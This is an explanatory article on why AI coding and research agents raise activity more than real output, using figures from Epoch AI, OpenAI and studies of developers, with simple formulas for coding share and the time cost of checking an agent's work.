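The test uses the tasks and standards of one organisation, Epoch AI, whose staff are experts in the subject. But its results agree with what OpenAI's researchers say. In interviews, they criticised agents' research judgment, complained about "AI slop", and credited people with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra. They also said OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

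### More code, fewer extra releases

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He et al., 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered developers to double their output with AI. Pull requests per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise.

That is a substantial gain, and it doesn't seem to have come from letting bad code through. But developers who must double their pull requests can split their work into smaller ones, and the count doesn't measure how useful each one was. Firms also tend to reverse changes that break something but keep code that is merely clumsy or unnecessary.

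The economists Demirer, Musolff and Yang studied how AI affected software releases and downloads as well as coding. MIT Sloan's account of their work, published in September, reports that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but releases by only 30%. Downloads did not increase as much as releases.

In OpenAI's figures, activity also grew much faster than success. By October, agents ran for an average of 5.7 eight-hour workdays per researcher per day, which The Rundown AI describes as an elevenfold increase. The median researcher used $2,400 worth of agent computing a day at list prices, 62% more than in September. Both figures include agents' work whether or not it was useful, and OpenAI says part of the rise in cost may come from a switch to more expensive models.

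### Why output grows more slowly than horizons

A release needs more than code. People have to decide what to build, agree on the design, test it with users and persuade someone to install it. If AI speeds up a share f of the work by a factor of s, and the rest takes as long as before, output rises by a factor of

1 / (1 − f + f / s)

With s at 2.8, the 30% rise in releases fits a coding share of about 36% of the work. At that share, instant and perfect coding would raise releases by only 56%, however long agents' time horizons became. The calculation is rough because s comes from the largest rise in activity, 180%, and activity isn't the same as speed.

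OpenAI also expects that, as agents take over some research tasks, the tasks hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time and limit the pace of research. Researchers ran more experiments per person in August than in any month since tracking began in January 2025, but they also had much more computing power. High-level planning still made up a tiny fraction of what the agents wrote.

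Checking takes time too. Suppose a task takes a researcher three hours, an agent completes it 46% of the time, and the researcher needs half an hour to check the result and does the task from scratch if the agent has failed. On average, the task then takes

0.5 + 0.54 × 3 ≈ 2.1 hours

Delegating the task this way saves 29% of the researcher's time. At March's success rate of 23%, it saved only 6%. If checking took an hour and a half, delegation would take longer than doing the task unaided, even at a 46% success rate. In general, delegation saves time only when the time spent checking, as a fraction of the task's length, is less than the agent's success rate. For a 27-hour task at a 50% success rate, checking would have to take less than 13.5 hours. A failed attempt can still contain something useful, which makes delegation a little more attractive than these figures suggest.

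AI-written work takes effort to check even in mathematics, where a computer can verify a formal proof. OpenAI released a collection of such results on 6 October. The next day, it withdrew three manuscripts because a sign error had undermined an argument, and it revised fourteen others.

The researchers' own estimate of how much agents help is more modest than the growth in agent use would suggest. In a survey of 101 people at OpenAI, the median respondent would have given up 40% of their team for three months of access to frontier agents. If six people with agents can do the work of ten without, each is about 1.7 times as productive. Anthropic's staff informally report a much larger speed-up of 12-fold, at which a team could give up more than 90% of its people. The OpenAI question was hypothetical, and colleagues contribute things that agents don't, which may explain part of the difference.

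All of these limits on output can change. An agent that only wrote code faster would soon stop adding much, but one with a longer horizon might also take over testing, documentation and deployment. If AI sped up 80% of the work behind a release instead of 36%, by the same factor of 2.8, releases would roughly double. The effect of longer horizons therefore depends largely on which new parts of a job agents can do, and on whether people can trust the results without repeating the work.
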